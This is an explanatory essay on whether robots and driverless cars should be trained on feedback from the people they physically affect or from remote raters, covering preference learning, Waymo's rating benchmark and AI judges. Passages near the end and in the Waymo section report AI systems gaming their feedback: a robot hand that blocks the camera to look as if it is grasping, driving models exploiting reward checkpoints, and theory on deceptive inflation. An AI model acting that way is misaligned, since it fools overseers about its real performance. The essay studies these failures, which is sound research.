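# Feedback for training robots and vehicles: people who bear the physical consequences compared with remote raters

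## Who judges what a robot does, and how can their positions differ?

Developers train and test robots and driverless vehicles partly on human judgements. They can measure directly whether a parcel arrived or how far a car strayed from its lane, but it is much harder to write a formula for whether a robot passed somebody too closely, so they ask people. Some of the people they ask are at physical risk from the machine and others are not. A driverless car can injure its passengers and people nearby, but not a contractor who scores recordings of it from another city. Developers therefore have to choose whose judgement to use, and for what purpose.

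In an invented example, a knee-high delivery robot comes towards a pedestrian on a busy pavement, keeps its speed and passes half a metre from her leg. She steps aside. Afterwards she rates the pass 3 out of 7 in the operator's survey on her phone. The next day a contractor, paid by the clip, watches the same pass on video and rates it 4.

The robot is an *embodied system*, an AI system that acts physically, as are driverless cars and powered exoskeletons. The pedestrian is an *affected person*, someone the system can physically affect, whether or not they chose to use it. A passenger in a driverless taxi, a patient wearing an exoskeleton, the user of a robot arm and the co-worker at the next bench are also affected people. The pedestrian is also a *bystander* because she does not use the robot and it neither carries nor touches her. The contractor is a *remote rater*, someone who is paid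 to judge recordings or simulations and runs no risk from what they show.

Roboticists make similar distinctions. *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (2023), a review of how robots can signal their next movement, sorts the people around a robot by how closely they work with it, from collaborator down to bystander. A bystander in this scheme occupies the robot's space without sharing its task. In *Assessing Pedestrian Behavior Around Autonomous Cleaning Robots in Public Spaces*, Raab, Miller and colleagues (2025) use a more exact term, "incidentally copresent persons", for pedestrians who happen to be near the robot.

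### Six differences between the pedestrian and the rater

The person near the robot and the remote rater have different information. She heard the motor and knows she was about to step left, while he can replay the clip and notice the cyclist behind her. People affected by a robot also differ in what they know. For this reason, Lingam, Verstegen and colleagues (2025) separated recipients from bystanders in *Human interactions with delivery drones in public spaces*, which used interviews and focus groups to study parcel drones. A recipient expects the drone, but a bystander may not know why it is there.

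The risk of physical injury also varies a good deal between pedestrians, while a contractor rating the robot remotely faces none. Paez-Granados and Billard (2022), in *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, drove a 60 kg service robot into a dummy the size of a three-to-five-year-old. A chest impact at 3.1 metres per second, a jogging pace, gave an estimated 32% probability of serious injury. They found no significant risk of a serious chest injury at 1.0 and 1.5 metres per second. For an adult dummy struck on the lower leg, the estimated probability of a broken shin rose from 7.7% at the lowest speed to 33.2% at the highest. Falling over afterwards could cause a serious head injury at any of these speeds.

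Probabilities like these describe *injury risk*, the chance and severity of physical harm, which engineers estimate from measurements or accident data. *Perceived safety* is how safe a person feels, and researchers mostly find it out by asking. The two can differ in either direction. A robot passing at walking pace may alarm someone it would barely bruise, and a fast, smooth one may seem pleasant to an adult while endangering the child beside him. Neither the pedestrian's 3 nor the contractor's 4 is a measurement of injury risk, since the contractor also reported only how the pass looked to him, in his case while sitting down.

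The pedestrian may have been startled, and the contractor probably was not. People near robots also express something like a judgement through the distance they keep. *Assessing pedestrian responses to autonomous and personal mobility robots* (Wojcikiewicz, Billard and Paez-Granados, 2026) analyses recordings of real crowds. In the dataset with the faster robot, pedestrians kept about 0.23 metres more clearance from it than from other pedestrians when the space was fairly empty, and about 0.05 metres more when it was crowded. Clearance also grew with the robot's speed. The researchers think a sense of threat may explain this, which is plausible, though measuring distance alone cannot distinguish fear from ordinary prudence.

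The people who judge a robot also differ in how much control they have over it. A contractor watching a video of a robot passing a pedestrian can't change what happens. The pedestrian can, though mostly by giving way. A passenger with a stop button has more control. For *Hello, I'm Delivering. Let Me Pass By*, Cheon and Shin (2026) spent a week in each of two Seoul districts walking alongside commercial delivery robots. People consistently made room for the robots, which rarely moved first and instead played a car horn or a recorded request to let them through. Cheon and Shin present these findings as partial, since their paper is mainly about the method.

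People can seem afraid of a robot when they are protecting their own interests. In *I was Confused by It; It was Confused by Me* (2022), an interview study with people who have visual impairments, one participant worried that a delivery robot would break her cane, "and then I would have a bigger problem", but not that it would injure her. Others wondered what their guide dogs would do. *Co-design Accessible Public Robots* (2024) describes how delivery robots blocked a dropped kerb that a wheelchair user needed to get off the road. A pedestrian who can step onto the grass has much less at stake in the same manoeuvre, while a customer waiting for lunch would rather the robot didn't stop at all. The contractor who scores the robot's behaviour also has a stake, because he earns more by scoring faster.

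The last difference between judges is how they were recruited and on what terms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which set the pattern for much later training on human feedback, contractors compared hundreds or thousands of pairs of clips, spending an average of three to five seconds on each pair. Who is selected can matter even when nobody is at risk. *CHARM* (Fang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) recruited 46 passers-by in a university building, rewarded them with snacks, and had them rate simulated robot-arm tasks on a screen. People with more experience of robots gave ratings that agreed somewhat more often with a score derived from expert demonstrations (a correlation of 0.25). Adding questionnaire answers about each person to a model that predicted the ratings raised its accuracy on a five-point scale from 33% to 56%. That increase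 probably overstates the effect, because the researchers split the data by rating and not by person, so the model could partly have used the answers to identify people whose other ratings it had been trained on.

So "near" and "far" each combine six things. If the pedestrian scores the pass a point lower than the contractor does, the difference could come from her fright, the lack of a stop button, the risk to the eggs in her bag, or the survey sample, because people who answer surveys about pavement robots are often the ones the robots annoy. A study that compares the two has to report which of these it varied.

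Pandey, Parasuraman and Doshi (2025), in *Integrating Perceptions*, show how hard that is even in a laboratory. They simulated a medical evacuation in which a robot carried 31 participants along an 11-metre route while 30 others stood beside it. The bystanders rated their safety at 5.46 out of 7 on average, and the people on board at 4.23. Everyone came from the same university and everyone was in the room, so neither recruitment nor physical presence is a likely explanation. But being carried changes exposure, control and the view of the robot all at once, and the experiment cannot say which of them cost the 1.23 points. (The same paper fits a personalised safety index to the answers and at one point reads it as evidence that the carried participants felt safer. The raw ratings contradict that.)

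### How a judgement becomes training

The two judges in the invented case influence the robot through their answers, not by programming it. Christiano and colleagues developed the process on video games and simulated robots. The system first produces some behaviour. Software then picks pairs of short clips, one to two seconds each in their experiments, and shows them to a person, who says which is better, calls a tie, or says the pair can't be compared. This answer is called a *preference comparison*. A neural network called a *reward model* learns from these answers to score clips, giving higher scores to those people preferred. A learning algorithm then adjusts the robot's behaviour to earn as much predicted score as possible, and the process repeats with clips of the new behaviour. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) proposes the same scheme for driverless vehicles, with annotators choosing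 the more ethically appropriate of two driving trajectories.

The usual bridge from scores to choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of behaviours A and B, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The predicted probability that a person prefers A to B is one half when their scores are equal and about 88% when A is two points ahead. Training adjusts the reward model's scores until these probabilities fit the choices people made. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cautions that such choices are not ground truth, because people make them under particular instructions, within a culture, and often with limited time.

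The formula contains only the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to both does not change the result. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) states this property for the model in general. Because the comparisons left the overall level of their rewards undetermined, Christiano and colleagues set the average to zero.

### When a gap between judges disappears

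Suppose the operator asks many people like the pedestrian and many like the contractor to rate three things the robot might do, then averages each group's scores for each action. For simplicity, one point on the rating scale counts as one point of reward.

| What the robot does | Remote raters | Pedestrians, uniform gap | Pedestrians, uneven gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops until she has gone by | 5 | 4 | 5 |
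| Slows down and passes at one metre | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Keeps its speed and passes at half a metre | 4 | 3 | 2 |

In the uniform case, the pedestrians rate every behavior one point lower than the remote raters do. Both groups still rate slowing down half a point above stopping, so both prefer it with a probability of 62%. Both also prefer slowing down to the fast, close pass 82% of the time. Comparisons from either group would therefore train the same robot, because they don't record the pedestrians' greater displeasure with every option.

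In the uneven case, the people affected mind stopping no more than the raters do, but mind the close pass two points more. They prefer slowing down to stopping only 38% of the time, so a robot trained on their comparisons would learn to stop. They prefer slowing down to the close pass 92% of the time, up from 82%. The size of a preference matters even where the order stays the same, because a developer may weigh the learned reward against something else, such as delivery time.

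Both sets of pedestrians give scores that average exactly one point below the raters' scores. So if a study reports only the average gap between people near a robot and people far from it, we cannot tell whether their comparisons would train different behaviour. Pandey and colleagues ran their robot in three modes, slow, fast and remotely driven, but published only pooled ratings, so the 1.23-point gap could be the same in every mode or vary widely between them.

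There is some reason to expect that a rater's position affects some ratings more than others. In *The effect of robot speed on comfortable passing distances* (Neggers, Cuijpers and colleagues, 2022), 32 people walked down a corridor past a humanoid robot at distances from 50 to 130 centimetres and rated their comfort after each pass. They rated the same distances lower when the passes had been getting closer from trial to trial than when they had been getting farther away (5.64 against 6.19 on average), and the gap was largest at the short distances. The experiment compared the same walkers in two orders, not walkers with remote raters, but it does show a shift in mood or expectation mainly affecting ratings of the close passes.

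A constant bias against robots cancels out of pairwise comparisons with or without the Bradley–Terry formula. If a person always picks the clip she would have scored higher, lowering both scores by the same amount doesn't change her choice, so the preference data never contains the bias. *Robometer* (2026), a reward model for robots, predicts the preferred video directly from both videos together instead of using the formula, which roughly doubled a measure of how well it ranked trajectories (from 0.325 to 0.655). Its preference labels would still not show a uniform gap in scores.

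A reliable comparison depends on the same person judging both actions. If the operator has only single ratings, they might build a comparison from the pedestrians' 4.5 for slowing down and the remote raters' 5 for stopping. Stopping would then look better, although both groups prefer slowing down in the uniform case.

A uniform gap between raters' scores also matters when somebody needs to know whether a behaviour is good enough, not just better than another. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, warns that a reward model is "not an absolute measurement device". A comparison of two bad passes will still rank one above the other. So the operator may use ratings to set a minimum and rule out any manoeuvre that scores below 4. The half-metre pass would then be allowed under the contractor's rating of 4 but ruled out under the pedestrian's 3.

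Neggers and colleagues found that the comfort of people walking in a corridor rose with their passing distance from a robot and then levelled off. They fitted a curve to the ratings and took 6 out of 7 as acceptable, a threshold they call arbitrary. This gave a passing distance of 80 centimetres between the centre of the robot and the centre of the person. The curve's maximum is 6.71, so judges who rated every distance one point lower would reach at most 5.71, and no distance would be acceptable to them. With a threshold of 5, the acceptable distance would be roughly 60 centimetres for the original walkers and 80 for the harsher judges.

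## Whose judgements train robots and driverless cars today?

Published methods for training and testing robots and driverless cars take most of their human judgements from remote raters, like the contractor in the invented case. It is harder to find out whose judgements shape the machines already on the street. For example, researchers at Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, have published a detailed description of a scoring method built on human ratings, but the company doesn't mention the method in its accounts of how it trains its taxis.

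### Waymo's Rater Feedback Score

In *WOD-E2E*, Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) released 4,021 recordings of situations that drivers rarely meet, such as a flock of birds in the road or a scooter falling in front of the car. They also introduced the Rater Feedback Score, which grades a driving model's planned path by comparing it with paths that people have already rated.

A rater watches a 20-second recording and picks the moment when the car has to make a decision. Software generates up to 64 possible paths for the next five seconds and usually narrows them to fewer than a dozen. The rater chooses three, including at least one good one, and scores each from 0 to 10. Each path starts at 10, and the rater deducts two points for a fault in safety, legality or reaction time and one for needless braking or inefficient driving. The rater may deduct more when several faults occur together. The rater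 can also play the recording forward to see what the other road users did next.

Under these rules alone, a path with a single safety fault still scores 8 points, above the 6 that Xu and colleagues treat as the minimum for safe and feasible driving. A collision would usually involve other faults too, so raters could deduct more points, but the published rules leave that to their judgement.

Software does the rest. It compares the model's path with each of the three rated paths at two instants, three and five seconds ahead. Around each rated path it draws a rectangle called a trust region. At 11 metres per second (40 km/h) or more, the model's path may be up to 1 metre to the side and 4 metres ahead or behind at three seconds, and up to 1.8 and 7.2 metres at five. These allowances shrink as the car's starting speed falls, down to half their full size below 1.4 metres per second, a walking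 pace. A path inside the rectangle receives the rater's full score, s. A path outside it receives

s × 0.1^(d − 1)

where d is the distance from the rated path divided by the allowance, taking whichever direction is worse. A path at twice the allowed distance therefore gets a tenth of the score. The software keeps the best of the three results at each instant, averages the two instants, and raises any result below 4 to 4.

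Suppose a car is travelling at 6.2 metres per second when a woman steps out between parked cars. At that speed the allowances are three quarters of their full size, so the car may be up to 3 metres ahead of or behind a rated path at three seconds and up to 5.4 metres at five. The rater has given 10 to braking until she has crossed, 7 to steering around her and 4 to carrying on. The model brakes, but starts rolling again too early. At three seconds it is 2.4 metres ahead of the braking path, which is within the allowance, so it gets the full 10. At five seconds it is 8.1 metres ahead, or 1.5 times the allowance, and gets 10 × 0.1^0.5, about 3.2. If neither of the other rated paths gives a better result, the final score is the average, 6.6.

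If the model had not braked at all, it would have matched the path rated 4 and scored 4. It would have scored 4 even if the rater had given that path a 1, because 4 is the lowest possible score. Driving onto the pavement, far from all three rated paths, would also have scored 4 for the same reason. The score therefore does not distinguish a poor plan from a disastrous one, which is a weakness in a measure meant for dangerous situations.

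The trust regions are also too coarse to capture differences that matter to people on foot. Even at the lowest speeds, two paths half a metre apart at three seconds can receive the same score. The delivery robot's two passes in the invented survey differ by only half a metre, yet one group of pedestrians minded the closer pass far more. Waymo designed the score for cars choosing between manoeuvres, and it would not reflect finer judgements about clearance, whoever made them.

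Xu and colleagues call the people who do this work "expert labelers" and "trained human raters". They don't report how many there were, where they lived, or how often two of them agreed about the same path.

### From a benchmark to the taxis

The Rater Feedback Score is primarily a benchmark for comparing models. In *MTR-VP*, Keskar, Trivedi and Greer (2025) trained their model on paths that cars had driven and used the score only to grade the result. Waymo ran a public competition on the benchmark in 2025. According to Waymo's *Challenges* page, there is no formal competition in 2026, but the leaderboards remain open.

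Some outside teams have gone further and trained on the score. One team used it as the reward for a driving model called Poutine in reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to earn a higher reward. Poutine reached 7.99, the best result among the entries that Xu and colleagues discuss in detail. They attribute much of its improvement to the match between the reward and the test. *Driving Intents Amplify Planning-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two ways a model can exploit such a match. Its path can wander between the three-second and five-second checks, and it can learn to aim for whichever highly rated path is easiest to hit. The researchers closed these loopholes by checking the path every second and blending the three ratings instead of taking the best.

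Researchers use remote raters' judgements to train driving models. This does not show that Waymo trains its taxis in the same way, and Waymo licenses the dataset for non-commercial use.

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an AI system called the Critic. In simulation, the Critic helps supply the rewards and penalties that the taxis' driving software learns from. On the road, it searches recordings for poor driving, and Waymo then generates better alternatives to use as training data. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the Critic also assesses "how comfortable the braking feels". Software does not feel braking, so somebody must have supplied a standard of comfort, but Waymo does not say whether it came from passengers, engineers, paid raters or a formula for deceleration.

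Passengers can also influence how the cars drive. Waymo lists feedback "from riders and communities" alongside the Critic as a source of driving problems to fix, and Waymo (2020) was already telling customers that their comments would help shape the technology. *Waymo's Backseat Drivers* (Efrati, 2019) reported on internal feedback from more than 10,500 trips. One passenger complained that the awkward end of his ride felt like being dropped off by his dad. An engineer can review the recording after a comment like that, but the comment doesn't rank one manoeuvre above another, as a preference comparison would.

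People at physical risk once played a larger part in the training. Waymo says it used to rely heavily on recordings of human driving, and those drivers were in the cars whose speed and distance they chose. Its driverless mileage now far exceeds that manual data. Human driving still provides some information about preferences. Vanhoucke's *Foundation Models for Autonomous Driving* presents Waymo research that uses "implicit feedback" from recorded demonstrations to adjust simulated traffic to human preferences, so that simulated cars yield to pedestrians and keep a better distance.

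### Motorway risk, rated in a browser

Waymo's raters judge whether a path is good driving. In *Perceived risk evolution in automated driving inferred from large-scale discrete ratings* (2025), He, Li and colleagues at Delft University of Technology asked remote raters how risky a drive seemed. They recruited participants through Prolific, a company that finds people for online studies, and showed them animated motorway scenes from the position of someone using an automated car. In some scenes the car ahead braked hard, and in others a vehicle cut in or the automated car had to merge. After each six-second clip, participants rated its most dangerous moment from 0 to 10.

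The final dataset has 141,628 ratings from 2,164 people, covering 105 scripted events. The researchers used these ratings to estimate how perceived risk rose and fell during each event, then trained a neural network to predict this from the vehicles' movements. The network's typical error on events left out of its training was about half a point, compared with 1.6 and 2.1 points for two older physics-based models.

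The curves can distinguish experiences that a single rating would merge. In one clip, the car followed another too closely throughout, and the risk both peaked and averaged at 5.4. In another, the car ahead braked suddenly and the danger then passed, so the risk peaked at 5.1 but averaged 2.8. A developer who penalised only peaks would treat these two rides as almost equally unpleasant.

The researchers checked the model mainly with 25 people in a driving simulator, who squeezed a pressure-sensitive handset harder as they felt more at risk. They did not validate it on people in moving vehicles. He and colleagues reduced each continuous record to a few peak values, like the ones the online participants gave, and their method reconstructed the rest well, with an average error of 0.29 points across nine events of a single type. Because this test compares the simulator participants with themselves,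 it shows that the method can fill in a curve between ratings, but not whether people watching at home give the ratings they would give in the car. He and colleagues put more weight on relative differences than on absolute levels of risk, because their online participants had no control and felt no motion.

For quality control, they discarded a participant's ratings of an event if their pattern over time had a correlation below 0.3 with the group average. This removes ratings from people who weren't paying attention, but it may also remove ratings from people who were frightened by something the others ignored. Each participant should have supplied 84 ratings, and judging by the final total, about 22% are missing.

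### Crowds and panels for robots

Crowdsourced training began with easier questions than how frightening a robot is. In 2023, MIT EECS's *New method uses crowdsourced feedback to help train robots* described one such system, HuGE (Human Guided Exploration), whose users choose which of two images shows a robot closer to its goal. The researchers gathered answers from 109 non-experts in 13 countries and used them to train real robot arms to draw the letter U and to pick up and place objects. Labelling 30 images or videos took less than two minutes.

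HuGE uses non-experts' answers only to guide where the robot explores next, not as a reward to maximise, because non-experts make mistakes. The robot keeps learning by itself if the answers are late or wrong. Remote rating suits this task well because a photograph shows whether a block is nearer its target, and someone standing beside the arm would have little to add.

Companies now sell remote judgements of harder questions. Prolific markets its participants to makers of "physical AI", meaning AI that controls machines. Its sales page, *The human feedback layer for physical AI*, advertises more than 200,000 participants in over 35 countries, who can compare videos of two robot movements side by side or rate how safe and natural a movement looks. Results for simple projects arrive within hours. Customers can select participants by age, ability or hand size, and can call back the same group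 to test a later version of the robot. Prolific also offers people to operate robots remotely to produce demonstrations, and households to evaluate home robots during pilots.

The details of a rating task can matter as much as the choice of rater. According to *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, preference labels depend on the instructions and on how the task presents the scene. In *Safety-Oriented Trajectory Ranking from BEV Perception Outputs*, Pohl, Frauendorfer and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people to choose between pairs of driving paths in simplified overhead videos. All 21 rejected a path that hit a car, and 20 rejected one that hit a pedestrian. But 7 of the 20 who answered another question chose the path that hit a cyclist. The researchers suspect that the cyclist was hard to see in the drawing, which is much more likely than participants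 preferring a collision. A reward model trained on those answers would still learn from them as if they were real preferences.

In other set-ups, the rater judges simulated events. For two of the methods in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), a single user labelled sequences produced by a world model, a learned simulator that predicts what would follow from an action. The user could skip a question when the simulated sequence made no sense. A good label was worth 10 points, a neutral one 0 and an unsafe one −1. The researchers, not the user, set these values, under which one good label outweighs nine unsafe ones.

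### AI judges

A developer can also train an AI model to imitate the raters and then have it judge in their place. Sun, Xie and colleagues (2026) did this at the chip company NVIDIA in *DriveJudge*, using a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text. They first collected clips of human driving that existing rules had scored badly and asked annotators whether the driving was still reasonable in context. The annotators' yes-or-no answers cover 33,577 two-second windows, 15.3% of which show driving failures.

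In DriveJudge, the model selects which of seven rules apply to the scene, including lane keeping, collision avoidance, progress and comfort. Ordinary software then measures how well the car followed those rules and combines the results. If a car crosses the centre line to get around roadworks, for example, the model can switch off the lane-keeping rule.

DriveJudge's scores match human judgements much better than the older rule-based score does. Given one reasonable and one unreasonable clip, DriveJudge ranks the reasonable one higher about 79% of the time, compared with 58% for the rules alone. Its improvement over a trivial strategy is smaller when it classifies single clips as reasonable or unreasonable. At its best setting it is right about 84% of the time, while calling every clip in the test reasonable would be right 77% of the time.

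DriveJudge involves people less directly than the Waymo benchmark does. It learned from human judgements of some clips and now judges driving that no person needs to watch. In a second test, it picked the better of two paths with 83% accuracy, measured against answers that GPT-4 had chosen and people had checked.

If annotators had called a clip reasonable but the comfort rule gave it a low score, Sun and colleagues trained the model to treat comfort as irrelevant in that scene. This is sensible for an emergency stop, but it means that an annotator who did not feel the braking determines whether the passenger's discomfort counts at all.

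So far Sun and colleagues have tested DriveJudge only on recordings, where other road users can't react if the car takes a different path from the one recorded. They leave its use as a training reward to future work. Waymo already uses its Critic in training, but has published far less about how closely the Critic agrees with people.

### Why developers prefer remote raters

Cost is the obvious reason for using remote raters. In ten weeks, He and colleagues gathered online ratings from more than 2,000 people, while the simulator study they used as a check had 25 participants. Field studies add the cost of vehicles, insurance and staff, and each participant sees only a few events.

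A recording can also be reused. Between 200 and 300 people rated each of the Delft events after seeing the same recording, whereas two pedestrians who meet the same delivery robot on different days meet it in different crowds and weather. Once Waymo's raters have scored three paths, researchers can test any number of later models against those scores without collecting new ratings.

Xu and colleagues searched 6.4 million miles of driving for rare situations and found them in about one mile in 3,000. A passenger who filled in a form after every ride would therefore mostly report on uneventful traffic.

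Safety is the strongest argument. In the harshest of the Delft scenes, a car five metres ahead brakes violently at 120 km/h. No ethics committee would let researchers put volunteers through that on a motorway. Waymo's raters likewise need to see good paths next to bad ones, some of which end in collisions.

Remote raters can also provide the comparisons between alternatives that a reward model needs. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), raters also record the reasons for each choice, and the reward model learns from those too. The pedestrian in the invented case experienced the robot passing her only once. She can say that it came too close, but not how she would have felt if it had stopped, unless someone arranges for her to meet it again.

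### Who is missing

All the participants in the Delft study held driving licences and took the position of someone using the automated car. That leaves out children, most blind people and anyone else who doesn't drive, although they meet these cars on foot. A panel company could recruit some of them. A developer could ask wheelchair users to compare videos of a delivery robot at a dropped kerb, and they would probably notice things that other raters miss, though they would still be rating remotely.

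The criteria also largely leave out the experience of people outside the car. Waymo's raters deduct points for collisions, near-misses and other unsafe conditions, for breaking the law, for reacting late, and for braking or driving slowly without need. A pass that frightens a cyclist without endangering him doesn't clearly fall under any of these. DriveJudge's comfort rule covers harsh braking and jerky motion, which passengers feel. Its rules on pedestrians are mainly about not hitting them.

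A reporter for Axios (2026) described riding in a Waymo that stopped for a woman who seemed ready to cross the road away from a crosswalk. Oncoming cars stopped too. She waved the Waymo on twice, but it didn't move, and eventually she threw up her hands and crossed. The reporter could rate the ride afterwards, but the woman would have had to contact Waymo to complain. A remote rater using Waymo's published criteria might have taken off one point for overcautious braking, or none, since stopping for somebody at the roadside looks like safe driving.

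## What can a rater watching from afar not know?

A remote rater can care about the person in a recording as much as that person cares about herself and still misjudge what the machine did to her, because the recording may leave out something she knew. This lack of information is a separate problem from the rater's lack of fear or personal stake. An experiment that puts some people beside a robot and others in front of a screen changes all three at once, but theorists and experimenters have also studied information separately.

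### What a recording leaves out

On video, a robot arm that hands someone a mug gently may look the same as one that jams the handle into her palm. In *Visual estimation of the force applied by another person* (Ujitoko and Kawabe, 2022), actors pressed a finger into elastic blocks with 9.8, 19.6 or 29.4 newtons, roughly the weight of one, two or three kilograms. In half the clips, they also shook their hands slightly to imitate the tremor that comes with effort. The fake tremor affected observers' force ratings more than the real force did (partial eta squared, a measure of effect size, was 0.31 for the tremor and 0.12 for the force). How far the finger sank in hardly affected the ratings, perhaps because observers attributed it to a soft block.

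People seem to rely most on trembling muscles to judge effort, but a motor-driven arm has no muscles. Someone watching a video of a robot pressing on a patient's shoulder would therefore lack that cue, and might mistake a harmless rattle for effort.

Researchers ask remote raters to judge force even though the raters can't feel it. In *Laypersons versus experienced surgeons in assessing simulated robot-assisted radical prostatectomy*, crowdworkers watched videos of simulated robotic operations and scored the surgeon's "force sensitivity" and depth perception, among other skills, from 1 to 5. In *Evaluating the evaluators*, crowdsourced scores on a similar scale did not distinguish novices from experts in two procedures. The raters' lack of surgical knowledge could explain that result, as could their inability to feel the force. But surgeons also benefit from feeling what they do. In *Novel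 force feedback technology improves suturing in robotic-assisted surgery*, surgeons whose equipment let them feel force applied an average of 1.96 newtons, compared with 2.53 for those without it.

How hard a care robot presses can be much of what the patient minds. *Assistax* (2025), a set of simulated care tasks for testing robots, describes a patient's preferences in terms of how hard the robot presses, how fast it moves and how often it makes new contact. A camera with a clear view can record the speed and count the contacts, but it does not measure the pressure.

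A remote rater also can't feel acceleration or vibration. In *Exploration into the Needs and Requirements of the Remote Driver*, people drove a real automated vehicle from a workstation that didn't move. They said the wheel and pedals felt different and they got less feedback from the vehicle. They also found their view slightly limited, although three screens covered about 180 degrees. *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (Mutzenich, Durant and colleagues, 2021) argues that designers should give such operators more of a sense of being in the vehicle. A rater scoring clips needs this less from moment to moment because he isn't steering, but he may be judging whether braking he didn't feel was comfortable.

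Remote raters can hear what happened if the sound was recorded and their speakers are on, but it is harder for them to learn about events outside the frame. For example, a delivery robot's forward-facing camera does not film a person whose ankle the robot has just clipped.

### The hand in front of the object

A flat image also loses depth, which can mislead raters. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot was supposed to learn to grasp objects from evaluators' comparisons of clips. Instead, it learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, and the evaluators approved because it appeared to be grasping the object.

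Some of the robot's early movements happened to look like grasping, the evaluators preferred them, and training made them more common. Nothing in the account suggests that the robot planned to fool anyone. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier to judge. Anyone standing beside a real version of the robot could have leaned over to see whether it was holding the object.

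Christiano and colleagues' training method allowed for mistakes by assuming that a rater answers at random 10% of the time. That helps with slips of attention, which are random and tend to average out over many answers. But the evaluators' mistake about the hand always favoured the same movement, so more answers would only have reinforced the error in the reward model.

### Training a robot to look good

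*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a general theory of this kind of failure. In its model, a rater sees only part of what happened and uses it to form a belief about the rest, which assigns a probability to each possible course of events. He then judges each behaviour by its expected value, the average of the possible values weighted by those probabilities. The chance that he prefers one behaviour to another follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with these expected values in place of the actual ones, if we leave out a constant for how consistent he is.

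Ordinary training software treats the rater's choices as if he had seen everything. Given unlimited comparisons, it therefore learns how good each behaviour looks to him, up to a constant, and the robot learns to do whatever looks best. Sometimes this is also the best behaviour. Lang and colleagues prove that when it isn't, it has at least one of two faults, provided that the same events always produce the same recording.

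One fault is *deceptive inflation*, in which raters overestimate the robot's behaviour more than they would overestimate the best behaviour, so it looks better to them. The other is *overjustification*, in which the robot corrects an unfairly low impression of its work but does the job less well overall as a result. The original examples concern software assistants. One hides the error messages from a failed installation, and another fills the log with details the user would rather not read, to prove that an installation worked. A care robot would show the first fault if it learned to grip hard only where its own arm blocked the camera. A driverless car would show the second if it learned to brake far too early to show raters it had noticed a pedestrian.

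In this theory, "deceptive" describes an effect on the rater's beliefs and requires no intention. The theory also assumes that the rater weighs probabilities and values in an orderly way, which real people often don't do. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption optimistic and expect problems in practice to be at least as bad as those the theory predicts.

The gap closes in one situation, when a rater knows exactly how the robot tends to behave and reasons perfectly about the consequences. He would then be right on average even if he saw nothing at all. He therefore needs to know how often hidden events happen, even if he can't tell when they do.

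### A handover that sometimes hurts

An invented example shows how large the effect can be. A robot can hand over a mug slowly, which is worth 6 to the person receiving it. A fast handover is worth 8 if it goes well and 2 if it hurts her. It hurts 40% of the time, so on average it is worth

0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6

which is slightly less than the slow one. On video, painful and painless handovers look the same. The remote raters know that a fast handover can hurt but assume that it happens only 5% of the time, so to them it is worth

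0.95 × 8 + 0.05 × 2 = 7.7

By the Bradley–Terry formula, the remote raters prefer the fast handover with a probability of about 0.85, while judges who knew the true rate would prefer it with a probability of 0.40. Both groups give the same value to every outcome, including the pain, so their feedback would train different robots only because they disagree about how often the pain occurs.

This is also a case of deceptive inflation. When the robot switches from slow to fast handovers, its apparent value rises from 6 to 7.7 while its real value falls from 6 to 5.6. The raters overestimate every painful handover by 5.7 points and underestimate every painless one by 0.3.

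The raters don't need a perfect estimate to rank the two handovers correctly. The handovers are equally good when the fast one hurts a third of the time, so a rater who assumes a higher rate will prefer the slow one. Guesses of 60% and 20% are equally far from the true rate of 40%, but only the guess of 20% would lead a rater to train the wrong behaviour. With other numbers, the rater who guessed too low would be the one to rank the handovers correctly.

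### Correcting for what raters believed

A developer who knew what the raters had assumed could try to allow for it. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes treating feedback as a judgement of what the rater believed had happened. If a rater approved because he thought the hand in front of the object was grasping it, his approval should count in favour of grasping.

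In the handover example, the developer would know that the raters assumed a 5% chance of pain. If she set the value of the slow handover at 6, she could infer from their comparisons that the fast one was worth 7.7 to them. But that gives her one equation with two unknowns, the value of a painless handover and the value of a painful one. The true values, 8 and 2, fit the equation, but so do 7.9 and 3.9. At the real 40% chance of pain, the second pair would make the fast handover worth 6.3, which is better than the slow one. Raters with either pair of values would give identical answers, so the developer couldn't find out which pair was right by collecting more data of the same kind.

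Lang and colleagues call what is left undetermined the *ambiguity*, and show that it vanishes only in some cases. They tested the correction on simulated raters in four versions of their software examples. Ordinary training found the best behaviour in none of the four. Training that allowed for the raters' beliefs found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck. They also prove that when there is no ambiguity, a small error in what the developer assumes about the raters' beliefs causes only a small error in the values she infers.

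More varied clips can remove the ambiguity. Suppose the recipient jerks her hand back in some recordings, which makes the raters 80% sure that the handover hurt. People with the first set of values would value such a clip at 3.2 and people with the second at 4.7, so their comparisons would differ. Lang and Forré give the general condition, which is roughly that the raters' beliefs must vary enough between clips to distinguish all the things they care about.

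The difficulty is knowing what raters believe. Lang and Forré accept that this can't be specified exactly and suggest using large AI models to approximate it, though their paper is theoretical and doesn't test such an approximation. The learning system may also have to infer events it can't observe. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) derives a limit on the resulting error in the learned reward, including error from mistaken beliefs about those events.

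### What raters believe about the machine

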